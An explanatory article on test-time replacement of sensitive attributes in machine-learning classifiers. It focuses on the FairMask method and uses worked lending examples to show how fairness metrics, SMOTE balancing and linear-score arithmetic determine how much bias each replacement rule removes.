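# Replacing or masking sensitive attributes at test time: what it changes in predictions and whether it removes bias

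## What does it mean to replace a sensitive attribute at test time?

Replacing a sensitive attribute at test time is a way of making a machine-learning model's decisions fairer without retraining or otherwise changing the model. A sensitive attribute (or protected attribute) is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which decisions should not discriminate. A model trained on data that includes such an attribute normally needs its value for every new person. Replacement means giving the model some other value instead of the person's true one. Some researchers call this masking.

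Most research on the technique is about classifiers, which here means models that sort people into two outcomes, such as loan or no loan. The favourable outcome is the one a person would want.

Suppose a bank wants a classifier to decide on loans. Its records list each past borrower's income, weekly working hours and sex, and whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. If men in the records repaid somewhat more often than women with the same income and hours, the classifier will probably give some weight to sex. The training algorithm cannot determine whether the difference reflects something real about the borrowers or arose because the bank used to give women worse terms.

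Test time begins after training, when the bank gives the finished classifier cases it wasn't trained on. These may be records set aside for an evaluation or applications from actual customers. The classifier may refuse a woman and approve a man with the same income and hours. With replacement, the bank changes the entry in the sex column before each prediction instead of building a new classifier.

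### Where a bank can intervene

Most fairness methods act on something other than the test-time input. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications and sorts them by the stage at which each method acts. Pre-processing methods change the training data, for instance by relabelling some past refusals as approvals. In-processing methods change the training itself, often by adding a penalty for unequal outcomes to the objective, the quantity the training algorithm tries to optimise. Post-processing methods are applied after the classifier has been trained. Many of them change its outputs, and one approves borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group and refuses borderline applicants from the advantaged group. In-processing was the most popular, with 212 publications against 123 for pre-processing and 56 for post-processing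 (some publications count more than once).

Replacing a sensitive attribute at test time changes the input after training but before the model produces any output to correct. Hort and colleagues class such changes as "input correction", a category they place under post-processing. They found only two publications in this category in their searches, the last of which was in July 2022.

Researchers disagree about how to classify FairMask, the best-known replacement method. Peng, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), who introduced it in *FairMask*, call it a hybrid of pre-processing and post-processing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it as a point of comparison in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* and list it under pre-processing. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) says it could count as post-processing. The disagreement is understandable, because FairMask relies on a second model that learns from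 the training data but replaces the attribute only when a new case arrives. The label matters less than the fact that a bank can add replacement to a classifier already in use.

### Four replacement rules

The value that goes in place of the true one is the synthetic attribute. There are four common rules for producing it:

- A constant. The bank enters every applicant as male, say.
- A shuffled value. The bank takes the sex column for a whole batch of applicants and deals its entries out again at random, which is the naive baseline that Peng and colleagues compare FairMask with.
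- A predicted value. An attribute predictor, meaning a model that guesses the protected attribute from the other features, guesses each applicant's sex from income and hours, and the classifier gets the guess. This is FairMask's rule.
- An average over all values. The classifier scores each applicant once as a man and once as a woman, and the bank uses a weighted average of the two scores, as Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2019) propose in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*.

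The averaging rule belongs with the others because it also leaves the trained model unchanged and makes the decision independent of the applicant's true entry, even though it does not replace that entry with just one false value.

Some American hospitals applied the constant rule to a standard formula for estimating kidney function from a blood test. The formula contained a term for Black patients, and the hospitals left it out, so every patient got the result that the formula would have given a non-Black person. Researchers later refitted the formula on data without race instead, which changed the weights on the blood test, age and sex.

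That second formula is an attribute-blind model, meaning one trained without the protected attribute. Computer scientists call this approach fairness through unawareness. People easily confuse it with replacement because both methods make decisions without a person's true sex or race, but the two can produce different decisions for the same applicant. If the bank deletes the sex column before training, the algorithm has to fit the repayment records using the remaining columns, and it may give more weight to working hours because they are correlated with sex. If the bank trains with the column and replaces its contents afterwards, the weights on income and hours stay as they were when the model was fitted with sex included.

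### Direct use and proxies

In this example, hours worked is a proxy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) defines proxies as features that correlate with protected attributes. A proxy can be a single feature, such as the name on a résumé, or a combination of features, such as a person's browsing history. The paper calls fairness through unawareness ineffective because the other features still encode the deleted attribute. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) gives the languages a person speaks at home as another example and recommends distinguishing a protected attribute from its proxies.

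Proxies can be hard to spot. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a study of lending, adopts an existing distinction between simple proxies, where one feature is linked to the protected attribute, and complex proxies, where several features are linked to it only in combination. A check of overall correlation can miss even a simple proxy. Suppose 3% of women and no men tick a certain box on a loan form. The box correlates only weakly with sex because almost everyone leaves it empty, but it identifies everyone who ticks it as a woman, and a flexible enough classifier can treat those women differently on that basis.

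So a protected attribute can affect a decision directly, when the classifier uses the attribute itself, or indirectly, through proxies. Grabowicz and colleagues have an example with interest rates that makes the difference plain. A fair loan clerk sets the rate as

rate = base rate − relative salary.

A clerk who discriminates directly adds a term for race, positive for non-White applicants and negative for White ones:

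rate = base rate − relative salary + race.

Now suppose that applications arrive online, without race. The same clerk can add a term for the applicant's zip code or first name:

rate = base rate − relative salary + proxy.

Replacing race with a constant in the directly discriminating formula would give every applicant the same surcharge or discount, which would remove the discrimination. The formula that uses zip code has no race entry to replace, so this method would not change it. A trained classifier can contain both kinds of term.

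US law makes a related distinction. Sharma explains that disparate treatment means using protected attributes or proxies for them to make decisions, while disparate impact means that a process that looks neutral produces disproportionate outcomes across groups. But a feature can correlate with a protected attribute and still be acceptable to use, both legally and by common sense. Grabowicz and colleagues cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a promotion exam met the standard of business necessity even though its results were associated with race. Indirect influence is therefore much harder to judge than direct use, because someone has to decide which features a bank may legitimately rely on, and can't do so from correlation alone.

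### Measuring a gap

Researchers usually measure bias with a few standard metrics. Here are 200 invented applicants for the bank's loans. Because they are invented, we can know who would have repaid.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 50 |
| Would repay, and the classifier approves | 48 | 32 |
| Would default | 40 | 50 |
| Would default, and the classifier approves | 12 | 8 |
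| All approvals | 60 | 40 |

The group that tends to get the favourable outcome, here men, is conventionally called the privileged group, and the other is called the unprivileged group. The definitions below follow *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper that introduced a widely used open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing bias.

Statistical parity difference (SPD) is the unprivileged group's rate of favourable predictions minus the privileged group's. The classifier approves 40% of women and 60% of men, so SPD = 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. Zero means equal rates, and a negative value means the privileged group has the higher rate.

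The disparate impact ratio (DI) divides the same two rates instead of subtracting them: 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67. Equal rates would give 1.

Equal opportunity difference (EOD) compares true positive rates, so unlike SPD and DI, it depends on who would actually repay. A group's true positive rate is the share of its good borrowers whom the classifier approves, which is 32/50 = 0.64 for women and 48/60 = 0.80 for men. EOD is therefore 0.64 − 0.80 = −0.16.

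Average odds difference (AOD) also uses the false positive rate, which is the share who get a loan among people who would default. This rate is 8/50 = 0.16 for women and 12/40 = 0.30 for men, a difference of −0.14. AOD is the average of the differences in true and false positive rates: (−0.16 − 0.14) / 2 = −0.15.

A well-known threshold for an acceptable DI is 0.8. *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (2020) explains that this "four-fifths rule" comes from US guidelines on employee selection, and that a lower value usually leads to further investigation. The invented bank's DI of 0.67 is below this threshold. For SPD, researchers often accept a gap below 0.1, but *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes this threshold as a research convention without legal force.

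Papers compute these metrics in slightly different ways, so published figures need some care. DI is the most confusing case. Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, report the distance of the ratio from 1, so that smaller is better for every fairness metric in their tables. On that scale the bank's DI is 0.33. Many papers do the same, and not all of them explain this. Peng and colleagues define DI as the plain ratio, but their results also treat smaller values as better. On Adult, a dataset of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, they report an SPD of 18% and a DI of 78% for sex with an ordinary classifier. If 78% were the plain ratio, the classifier would have to predict a high income for about 82% of men, although only 24% of people in the dataset have one. The figure must be a distance from 1, which makes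 the ratio about 0.22.

How to read the ratio also depends on which prediction a paper counts. Some lending datasets use default as the outcome to predict. In the table above, the classifier in effect predicts default for 60 women and 40 men, a ratio of 1.5, and here a value above 1 means women fare worse.

Li and colleagues also calculate AOD slightly differently. They take the absolute values of the two differences before averaging them, whereas the standard version keeps the signs. For the invented bank, both versions give 0.15, apart from the sign. But suppose the classifier approved 23 of the 50 women who would default, instead of 8. Their false positive rate would be 0.46, which is 0.16 above the men's, while their true positive rate would still be 0.16 below. The standard AOD would then be zero because the two gaps cancel out, while Li and colleagues' version would be 0.16.

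These metrics all compare groups, whereas the flip rate is the share of individuals whose prediction changes when only their protected attribute changes. To compute it, the bank runs each of the 200 applications through the classifier twice, once as it stands and once with the opposite sex entered. Suppose the classifier refuses 14 women whom it would approve as men, and approves 10 men whom it would refuse as women. The flip rate is then 24/200 = 0.12. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) proposed an early version of this measure, called causal discrimination, in *Fairness Testing*. They count over all the inputs a program could receive, while Peng and colleagues count only the people in the test data.

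Galhotra and colleagues wanted the new measure because group gaps can miss discrimination. They imagine a loan program that approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are identical, but the program treats the two colours differently. A gap can also appear when the program ignores the attribute. If a program considers only income and savings, and older people tend to have more of both, it will approve a larger share of older applicants, even though changing the age on an application would never change the decision.

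This second program is the relevant one for judging replacement. To evaluate a classifier after replacement, researchers feed it the synthetic attribute but group people by their true one. Suppose the invented bank does this and the classifier now approves 55 men and 45 women, so SPD has gone from −0.20 to −0.10. The bank may have removed half of the bias, or it may have removed only the visible use of sex, with the remaining bias now affecting women through their working hours.

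Peng and colleagues address the objection that FairMask might "merely hide the bias". They reply that bias went down when they measured it using people's real attributes, though it may not have disappeared. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that only the label in the column changed, but it doesn't explain the remaining ten-point gap. SPD would be −0.10 whether the gap came from lower incomes among women in the bank's records, which the bank may be entitled to consider, or from the classifier using short hours as a sign that an applicant is a woman.

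## How does FairMask produce the synthetic values?

FairMask replaces an applicant's true sex with a guess based on their other features. Peng and colleagues first published the algorithm in 2021 under the name xFAIR.

### The algorithm

The bank first trains an ordinary classifier on its records, including each borrower's true sex. FairMask then adds these steps:

1. Split the columns of the training records into the protected attribute and the other features, leaving out the outcome (whether the borrower repaid).
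2. Balance the records with a technique called SMOTE, so that they contain as many women as men.
3. Fit an attribute predictor to the balanced records. To get several predictors, repeat steps 2 and 3.
4. When a new applicant arrives, give the other features to every predictor and take a weighted vote on the applicant's sex.
5. Overwrite the applicant's true sex with the result of the vote.
6. Run the unchanged classifier on the edited application.

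FairMask trains only the attribute predictor on the balanced records and leaves the classifier's training data unchanged. The predictor's inputs also exclude the outcome, which is unknown for a new applicant who hasn't yet repaid or defaulted. SMOTE involves chance, so each repetition produces a slightly different predictor, and voting reduces the effect of this randomness. The published pseudocode doesn't define the weights in the vote.

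Peng and colleagues use a random forest as the classifier and a decision tree as the attribute predictor. A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone works more than 40 hours a week. A random forest combines the predictions of many such trees, each grown with some randomness. Peng and colleagues also tried a small neural network and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model, as classifiers, but no classifier was best on every dataset. Replacing the decision tree with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, made little difference.

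FairMask uses these two kinds of attribute predictor because people can read them. On the Adult census dataset, the predictor's rules show that men tend to have larger capital gains and longer working hours.

### Balancing the records with SMOTE

*SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) introduced the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique for data in which one class is much rarer than the other. A model can score well on such data by ignoring the rare class. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammography dataset on which a decision tree was about 97% accurate, while always predicting the common class would have been 97.68% accurate. An attribute predictor can face a milder version of this problem. If 700 of the bank's 1,000 past borrowers are men, a predictor that always predicts "man" is right 70% of the time without distinguishing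 women from men.

The simplest remedy is to copy records from the smaller group. Chawla and colleagues found that heavy copying produced much larger decision trees, which were also worse at recognising the rare class. SMOTE creates new records instead. It takes a record from the smaller group, finds its nearest neighbours within that group (usually five), picks one of them at random and places a new record somewhere on the straight line between the two:

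new record = x + λ(y − x)

Here x is the original record, y is the chosen neighbour, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose x is a woman who earns $40,000 and works 30 hours a week, and y is a woman who earns $50,000 and works 40 hours. If λ is 0.3, SMOTE adds a record of a woman who earns $43,000 and works 33 hours. The bank needs 400 such records to have as many women as men in its data.

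Peng and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, which keeps income in dollars from outweighing hours worked when SMOTE looks for neighbours. They also turn categories into columns of zeros and ones, so plain SMOTE can create a synthetic person with a value of 0.3 in the "married" column.

The FairMask paper criticizes Fair-SMOTE, a rival method from Chakraborty and colleagues, partly for inventing records. Fair-SMOTE adds artificial people to the classifier's own training data until every combination of group and outcome is equally common. Nobody can check whether an artificial borrower would have repaid, so the classifier may learn something false from these records. FairMask also invents records, but they can affect only the guess about sex.

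That guess can still be skewed. Intharah and colleagues report that models trained on resampled data overestimate the probability of the rarer class. They identified 14 studies that measured how well predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes. Nine found a worse match after oversampling, four found no harm and one found mixed effects.

In FairMask, the rarer class is the smaller group, which in this example is women. Suppose a certain mix of income and hours is 1.5 times as common among women as among men. In the bank's original records, about 39% of the people with this mix are women, so the best guess is "man". After balancing, the share rises to 60% and the best guess becomes "woman". FairMask will therefore tend to label more applicants as women than there really are, which brings the two synthetic groups closer to equal size.

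### Two conjectures

Peng and colleagues assume that a person's sex is irrelevant to the decision. They conjecture that a classifier uses sex only because it stands in for other features. In the Adult dataset, men tend to work longer hours and people who work longer hours tend to earn more, so a classifier may base a prediction of high income on being a man when it should base it on the hours. This is the reverse of the usual worry about proxies, in which hours stand in for sex.

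Their second conjecture is that people whose predicted attribute differs from their true one are the ones likely to suffer discrimination. If so, replacing the true value with the predicted one changes the decisions that most need correcting.

The first conjecture requires the dataset to contain every feature that matters. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true of most real problems, and that when it isn't, the conflict between fairness and accuracy may have no solution.

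The conjecture also fits some kinds of bias much better than others. A random forest can use sex as a stand-in for hours even when it has the hours. Each split in a tree normally considers only a random selection of features, and a split that can't use hours may use sex instead. But Peng and colleagues also trace bias to "negative legacy", meaning wrong labels or past discrimination in the training records. Suppose the bank used to give women worse terms, which made them default more often. Sex then helps to predict repayment in its own right, even among people with the same income and hours, and the other columns can't fully replace it.

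They expect a classifier trained on such records to make biased decisions once the legacy has disappeared from newer data. Their experiments can't test this because the test set is a random 20% of each dataset, so any legacy in the training records would also be in the test records. *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, which has the same lead author, raises this problem about fairness testing in general.

### A woman with long working hours

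Peng and colleagues explain relabelling with the example of a woman in the Adult dataset who works long hours. Her hours raise her predicted chance of a high income, but her sex lowers it. Because long hours are typical of men in the training data, the attribute predictor labels her a man, and being a woman no longer lowers the classifier's prediction for her.

The invented bank can show the arithmetic. Suppose its classifier gives half a point for every $1,000 of income, half a point for every weekly working hour and six extra points to men, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. The attribute predictor labels anyone who works more than 40 hours a man and everyone else a woman. These four applicants would all score 48 without the points for sex:

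| Applicant | Income | Hours | Decision with true sex | Predicted sex | Decision with predicted sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $50,000 | 46 | 48, refused | Man | 54, approved |
| Ruth | $58,000 | 38 | 48, refused | Woman | 48, refused |
| Carl | $60,000 | 36 | 54, approved | Woman | 48, refused |
| Omar | $52,000 | 44 | 54, approved | Man | 54, approved |

FairMask helps Anna, the woman in the example, as intended. Carl's short hours lead the predictor to label him a woman, so he loses the six points and the loan. Peng and colleagues intend relabelling to work in both directions, and one could defend this result by arguing that Carl never deserved the extra points. But he fits the second conjecture poorly, because he was benefiting from the classifier's use of sex before FairMask relabelled him. Omar benefited in the same way and keeps his loan.

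Ruth is a bigger problem for the conjecture. She loses six points for being a woman, as Anna does, but FairMask doesn't change her entry because she works typical hours for a woman. The predictor picks out people who are unusual for their sex, who aren't necessarily the people the classifier treats unfairly because of it. In the final version of the paper, Peng and colleagues suggest that FairMask works by removing occasional mistakes in which a model uses the protected attribute unnecessarily. But in this example the classifier uses the sex column for all four applicants, before and after replacement.

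The method also depends on the attribute predictor making some errors. If the other features revealed everyone's sex perfectly, FairMask would relabel nobody, and both women would still be refused. Yet Peng and colleagues use SMOTE to improve the predictor.

*Whence Is A Model Fair?* takes nearly the opposite view of who the victims are. It matches people from different groups when the classifier gives them similar probabilities of a favourable outcome. It treats people with a match as free of discrimination and those without one as more likely victims. A woman who resembles men is more likely to have a match, so Anna would probably count as free of discrimination.

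This criterion is also flawed, because it can match people who would score differently if sex didn't count. A man whose income and hours are worth only 42 points also scores 48, so he would match Anna, even though she would score six points higher than him on income and hours alone. The matched people in that paper have equal rates of favourable predictions on every dataset without any correction, but this is almost guaranteed when the matching relies on the classifier's own probabilities.

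### What the relabelled people have in common

Peng and colleagues also offer some evidence for relabelling, from nine pairings of a dataset with a protected attribute. For each pairing, they calculate the ratio of unprivileged to privileged people separately for favourable and unfavourable labels. They do this first for the whole test set, then only for people whose predicted attribute differs from their true one. A ratio of 1 means equal numbers of each group.

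In six of the nine cases, the unprivileged group is heavily under-represented among favourable labels. In the other three, from one dataset of criminal defendants and one of Taiwanese credit card customers, it is heavily over-represented among unfavourable labels. Among the relabelled people, the unprivileged group does better on at least one of the two ratios in every dataset. Peng and colleagues conclude that relabelling can largely offset the bias.

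The trouble is that relabelled people aren't a random sample. The women among them resemble men and the men resemble women. Suppose the bank has 200 male and 200 female applicants, and its classifier approves them at these rates when it has their true sex:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Long hours | 60% of 140 | 45% of 60 |
| Short hours | 45% of 60 | 30% of 140 |
| All | 55.5% | 34.5% |

Whether hours are long or short, women's approval rate is 15 percentage points lower than men's. Overall, the bank approves 69 women and 111 men, a ratio of 0.62. An attribute predictor based on hours will relabel the 60 women with long hours and the 60 men with short hours. Both groups have an approval rate of 45%, so the ratio among relabelled people is 1. The ratio is 1 even though the bank hasn't replaced any values yet and the full penalty for being a woman is still in place, because the relabelled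 women's longer hours offset that penalty in the comparison.

The ratios also depend on the sizes of the groups. In two of the datasets, one on bank marketing and one on medical care, the ratio is below 1 for both favourable and unfavourable labels. A ratio of rates couldn't be below 1 for both, because a group with a lower approval rate has a higher refusal rate, so the ratios must compare numbers of people. If 300 women and 700 men had the same approval rate, the ratio would be 0.43 among both approvals and refusals. If the predictor then relabelled 80 women and 80 men who also had that approval rate, both ratios would rise to 1 among the relabelled people, even though the classifier had treated the two sexes equally.

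A more convincing test would compare the classifier's decisions for the relabelled people before and after replacement. Peng and colleagues also measure group gaps with FairMask in place, and that evidence doesn't depend on this argument about who gets relabelled.

### Speed and procedural justice

FairMask's practical advantages are easier to establish. The bank can train the attribute predictor without retraining its classifier. Peng and colleagues found FairMask faster than Fair-SMOTE on every dataset, by up to 600%.

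FairMask also extends easily to several attributes. To mask both sex and race, the bank treats both columns as protected and predicts each from the remaining features. Fair-SMOTE has to balance every combination of attributes and outcome, which means four groups with one two-valued attribute, eight with two and sixteen with three. Peng and colleagues tried FairMask on sex and race together in two datasets and report improvements for both attributes. But they measured each attribute separately, so the results don't show what happened to groups such as Black women.

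The FairMask paper makes the more ambitious claim that the method provides procedural justice, a legal term meaning that the process behind a decision should be fair and open to scrutiny, as well as the result being fair. It argues that the classifier never reads a person's true protected attribute after training. Two applicants who differ only in the sex column get the same synthetic value, because the predictor uses only the other columns, so they get the same decision.

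This guarantee follows from the design, but an attribute-blind model has it too. Peng and colleagues accept this but object to dropping the attribute because doing so can reduce accuracy or do little to narrow the gaps between groups.

The guarantee is also limited because sex can affect more than one column. In an example from *Fairness Invariants* (2026), changing a record's sex from male to female also requires changing "husband" to "wife". FairMask overwrites only the sex. If the bank's records contain the word "husband", the predictor can infer the applicant's sex from it, so a husband and a wife with otherwise identical applications may get different decisions.

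Peng and colleagues present their readable attribute predictor as a gain in transparency, but they also advise organisations to keep it confidential in real use so that users can't access the original protected attributes. If organisations do so, Carl couldn't inspect the rule that changed his recorded gender to female.

The bank may still need the attribute even if it is hidden from the classifier. Peng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody would need to collect it again once the system was built, but in the final version of the paper they concede that organisations still collect the true values for retraining.

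## What does replacement do to the predictions?

The effect of replacement is easiest to calculate for a linear score, which adds up weighted features:

score = a + bX + cS

Here X is an ordinary feature such as working hours, S is the protected attribute, and a, b and c are numbers that the training algorithm sets. FairMask's random forest isn't linear, but the linear case shows exactly which part of a gap each replacement rule removes.

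### The gap in a linear score

Suppose the bank records only whether applicants work long hours (X = 1) or short hours (X = 0), and codes men as S = 1 and women as S = 0. It has 100 male and 100 female applicants. The score estimates an applicant's chance of repaying:

score = 0.2 + 0.3X + 0.2S

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Long hours | 80 people, score 0.7 | 40 people, score 0.5 |
| Short hours | 20 people, score 0.4 | 60 people, score 0.2 |
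| Average score | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The gap between the average man and the average woman is 0.32. Part of it comes from hours. Long hours are more common among men by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, a difference that we can call Δx, and this contributes b·Δx = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The rest is the direct weight on sex, c = 0.2:

gap with the true attribute = b·Δx + c

If the bank enters every applicant as male, everyone gets the same 0.2 for sex, so only b·Δx = 0.12 of the gap remains. Entering everyone as female leaves the same gap, although every score is 0.2 lower. Shuffling the column also leaves a gap of 0.12, but only on average, because a single shuffle may by chance give one group a few more "man" entries than the other.

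Whether the remaining 0.12 is a problem depends on whether the bank should be using hours at all. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where c is zero, meaning that a customer's protected attribute adds no information about claims once the insurer knows the other features. Replacing the attribute could not change any price, but prices still differ between groups because the feature that determines them has a correlation of 0.1 with the attribute. Lindholm and colleagues consider these prices free of discrimination. They point out that a rule requiring statistical parity would stop this insurer from using the feature, while a competitor whose customers showed no such correlation could keep using it.

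Replacement can also widen a gap. If c were −0.1 instead of 0.2, men would lose points for their sex but gain them for their hours, and the total gap would be only 0.12 − 0.1 = 0.02. Replacing sex with a constant would raise the gap to 0.12. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested a related step, dropping the attribute before training. This made models somewhat fairer in two policy settings, had no effect in a third, and made models somewhat less fair on average in a fourth, which concerned inmates' mental health. An offsetting weight, like the negative c above, might explain the last result.

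### How much a guess puts back

With a predicted value, the gap depends on how often the attribute predictor says "man" about each group. Let J be the share of men it labels as men minus the share of women it labels as men. The average man then gets c times the first share for his synthetic sex, and the average woman gets c times the second, so

gap with a predicted value = b·Δx + c·J

In the example, the predictor uses only hours. It predicts "man" for the 120 applicants with long hours, because 80 of them are men, and "woman" for the 80 with short hours, because 60 of them are women. It therefore labels 80% of men and 40% of women as men, which makes J = 0.4 and the gap 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.20.

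A predictor that gives everyone the same label has a J of 0 and has the same effect as a constant, while a perfect predictor has a J of 1 and changes nothing. So the better the other features reveal an applicant's sex, the less replacing it with a predicted value changes the model's predictions.

Peng and colleagues say people often ask them whether the predictor simply restores the values they removed. They answer that it smooths out small local variations in the data. More exactly, for a linear score, the predictor restores a share J of the direct effect.

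That share can include information that the classifier wasn't using before. Suppose the applications also contain first names, which the classifier gives no weight but the attribute predictor can use. If names let the predictor label 98% of men and 2% of women as men, J is 0.96 and the gap is 0.312, almost the original 0.32. A woman's first name had no effect on her score before replacement, but now it determines the sex the bank enters for her.

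Balancing the records with SMOTE can also increase J. Suppose the bank has 800 male and 200 female borrowers, with the same habits as before. Men outnumber women even among those with short hours, by 160 to 120, so a predictor trained on these records labels everyone a man, and the gap is 0.12. After balancing, the predictor again labels borrowers with short hours as women, J rises to 0.4 and the gap rises to 0.20.

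A predictor maximises J by predicting "man" exactly when an applicant's features are more common among men than among women. A predictor trained on equal numbers of men and women learns to do this, so no guess from the same features could have a higher J than an ideal balanced predictor. This is a problem for FairMask because, in a linear score where the direct effect adds to the gap, FairMask's ideal predicted value would preserve the most of that effect.

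### The link with attribute-blind models

The bank could enter a probability instead of a definite guess. An applicant with long hours has an 80/120 ≈ 0.667 chance of being a man, and one with short hours has a 20/80 = 0.25 chance. Putting these numbers in place of S gives

- long hours: 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.667 ≈ 0.633
- short hours: 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25

The gap is now (0.633 − 0.25) × 0.4 ≈ 0.153, smaller than with definite guesses because the predictor no longer treats a two-in-three chance as a certainty.

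A model trained without the sex column would learn these same scores, given enough data. If the original scores are accurate, 56 of the 80 men (70%) and 20 of the 40 women (50%) with long hours repay, which is 76 out of 120, or 0.633. Among applicants with short hours, 8 men and 12 women repay, which is 20 out of 80, or 0.25.

The match isn't a coincidence. Let Y be 1 if an applicant repays and 0 otherwise. The law of iterated expectations says that the average outcome among people with the same features is the average for each sex, weighted by how common each sex is among them:

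E[Y | X] = P(S=1 | X) · E[Y | X, S=1] + P(S=0 | X) · E[Y | X, S=0]

The left side is the prediction of a correct attribute-blind model. If the full model is also correct, the expected outcome is a + bX + c for men and a + bX for women. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the right side simplifies to

a + bX + c · P(S=1 | X)

This is the original score with the probability of being a man in place of S.

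Lindholm and colleagues use this identity to criticise insurers who simply drop protected attributes. Such an insurer still weights the price for each sex by how likely that sex is given the customer's other features, and they call this proxy discrimination. The criticism also applies to replacement with an accurate probability, since the resulting scores are identical. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2025) describes an alternative, the averaging rule, which gives every customer the same weights, such as each group's share of the population.

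Hours can gain weight when the bank drops the sex column before training, an effect that statisticians call omitted-variable bias. For a linear model with one other feature, the new weight is

b′ = b + c · Cov(X, S) / Var(X)

The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of S from X. In the example it is 0.667 − 0.25 ≈ 0.417, so the weight on long hours goes from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.417 ≈ 0.383. The weight doesn't change if c is zero or if hours are uncorrelated with sex. More data doesn't remove the extra weight, because it isn't a result of chance.

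*omitted variable bias* (2015) derives the same formula for a model of wages based on education and race, and concludes that removing race is "likely to amplify discrimination". Removing race does increase the weight on education if Black people in the data have less education and lower pay for the same education, but it doesn't generally increase the total gap. In the bank's case, dropping sex cuts the gap from 0.32 to 0.153. The post recommends training the model with race, then removing the race term or replacing it with a constant. This makes sense if the aim is to keep the weight on education from absorbing the effect of race. In the bank's case, the same approach with sex would reduce the gap further, to 0.12.

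Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, reviewed eight algorithms commonly used in the American criminal justice system and found that all of them exclude race. They illustrate the effect of excluding race with 100 hypothetical defendants, half of them Black and half white. In this example, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record, and the model predicts who will fail to appear in court. When the model includes race, a record adds 0.541 to the predicted risk and being Black adds 0.330. When it excludes race, a record adds 0.707.

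Yang and Dobbie report the average predicted risk for each group, and the gap formulas reproduce their results:

| Model | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Trained without race | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Trained with race, then made race-neutral | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

In this linear model, the race-neutral version amounts to entering the same value for everyone's race. A definite guess of race from criminal record would have a J of 0.5 and leave a gap of about 0.44, so it would narrow the gap less than leaving race out of the model from the start. Yang and Dobbie stress that the shift in weight is arithmetic, so it occurs whether or not a criminal record causes people to miss court.

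### Where the match with attribute-blind models fails

FairMask gives the classifier a definite guess of the sensitive attribute rather than probabilities, so its scores generally differ from those of an attribute-blind model. In the bank's case, it guesses "man" for long hours and "woman" for short hours, which gives scores of 0.7 and 0.2. Hours now make a difference of 0.5, compared with 0.383 in the attribute-blind model and 0.3 in the original one. The classifier's weights haven't changed, but hours now also affect the score through the synthetic attribute.

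Probabilities from a balanced predictor wouldn't fully solve this either. Among the 800 men and 200 women, someone with short hours has a 57% chance of being a man, but a predictor trained on balanced records would estimate 25%. The match requires the true probability in the population the model is used on.

With a non-linear classifier, entering an average value for S isn't the same as averaging the predictions for each value. A decision tree trained on zeros and ones will usually split S at 0.5, so it treats 0.667 like 1. Logistic regression comes much closer to the average prediction. If it gives a man with long hours 0.7 and a woman with long hours 0.5, entering 0.667 produces a score of 0.638, while the weighted average of the two scores is 0.633. The bank can restore the match for any accurate model by scoring each applicant once as a man and once as a woman, then weighting the two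 scores by the applicant's probability of being each.

None of these refinements gives the classifier more information about an applicant. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that an estimate of the protected attribute computed from the other features adds no information about the true attribute beyond what those features already provide. They also warn that a related technique, which estimates a person's group and then applies a correction designed for that group, generally fails to achieve fairness. In their illustration, it leaves the original gap in place. FairMask doesn't correct the output this way, but it relies on the same kind of estimate.

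### Adding a threshold

Applicants receive decisions, not scores. Suppose the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.55:

| Value entered for sex | Men approved | Women approved | SPD | DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 80 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Everyone male | 80 | 40 | −0.40 | 0.5 |
| Predicted value | 80 | 40 | −0.40 | 0.5 |
| Shuffled value (on average) | 40 | 20 | −0.20 | 0.5 |
| Everyone female | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

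With true values, only men with long hours pass. Entering everyone as male lets the 40 women with long hours pass too. Predicted values produce the same decisions, even though the gap in average scores is 0.20 instead of 0.12. Predicted probabilities would also give these decisions, because 0.633 is above the threshold and 0.25 is below it.

Shuffling gives a smaller SPD than predicted values do, but only because it halves the approval rates of both men and women. Applicants with long hours now pass only if the shuffle assigns them the entry "man", so 60 of the 120 are refused at random, including 40 men who scored 0.7 with their true sex. Women's approval rate is still half of men's, as it is with predicted values.

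Peng and colleagues' experiments hint at this drawback. On the Adult census data, an ordinary random forest identified 53% of the people who had high incomes. Shuffling the sex attribute reduced this to 48%, while FairMask raised it to 56%.

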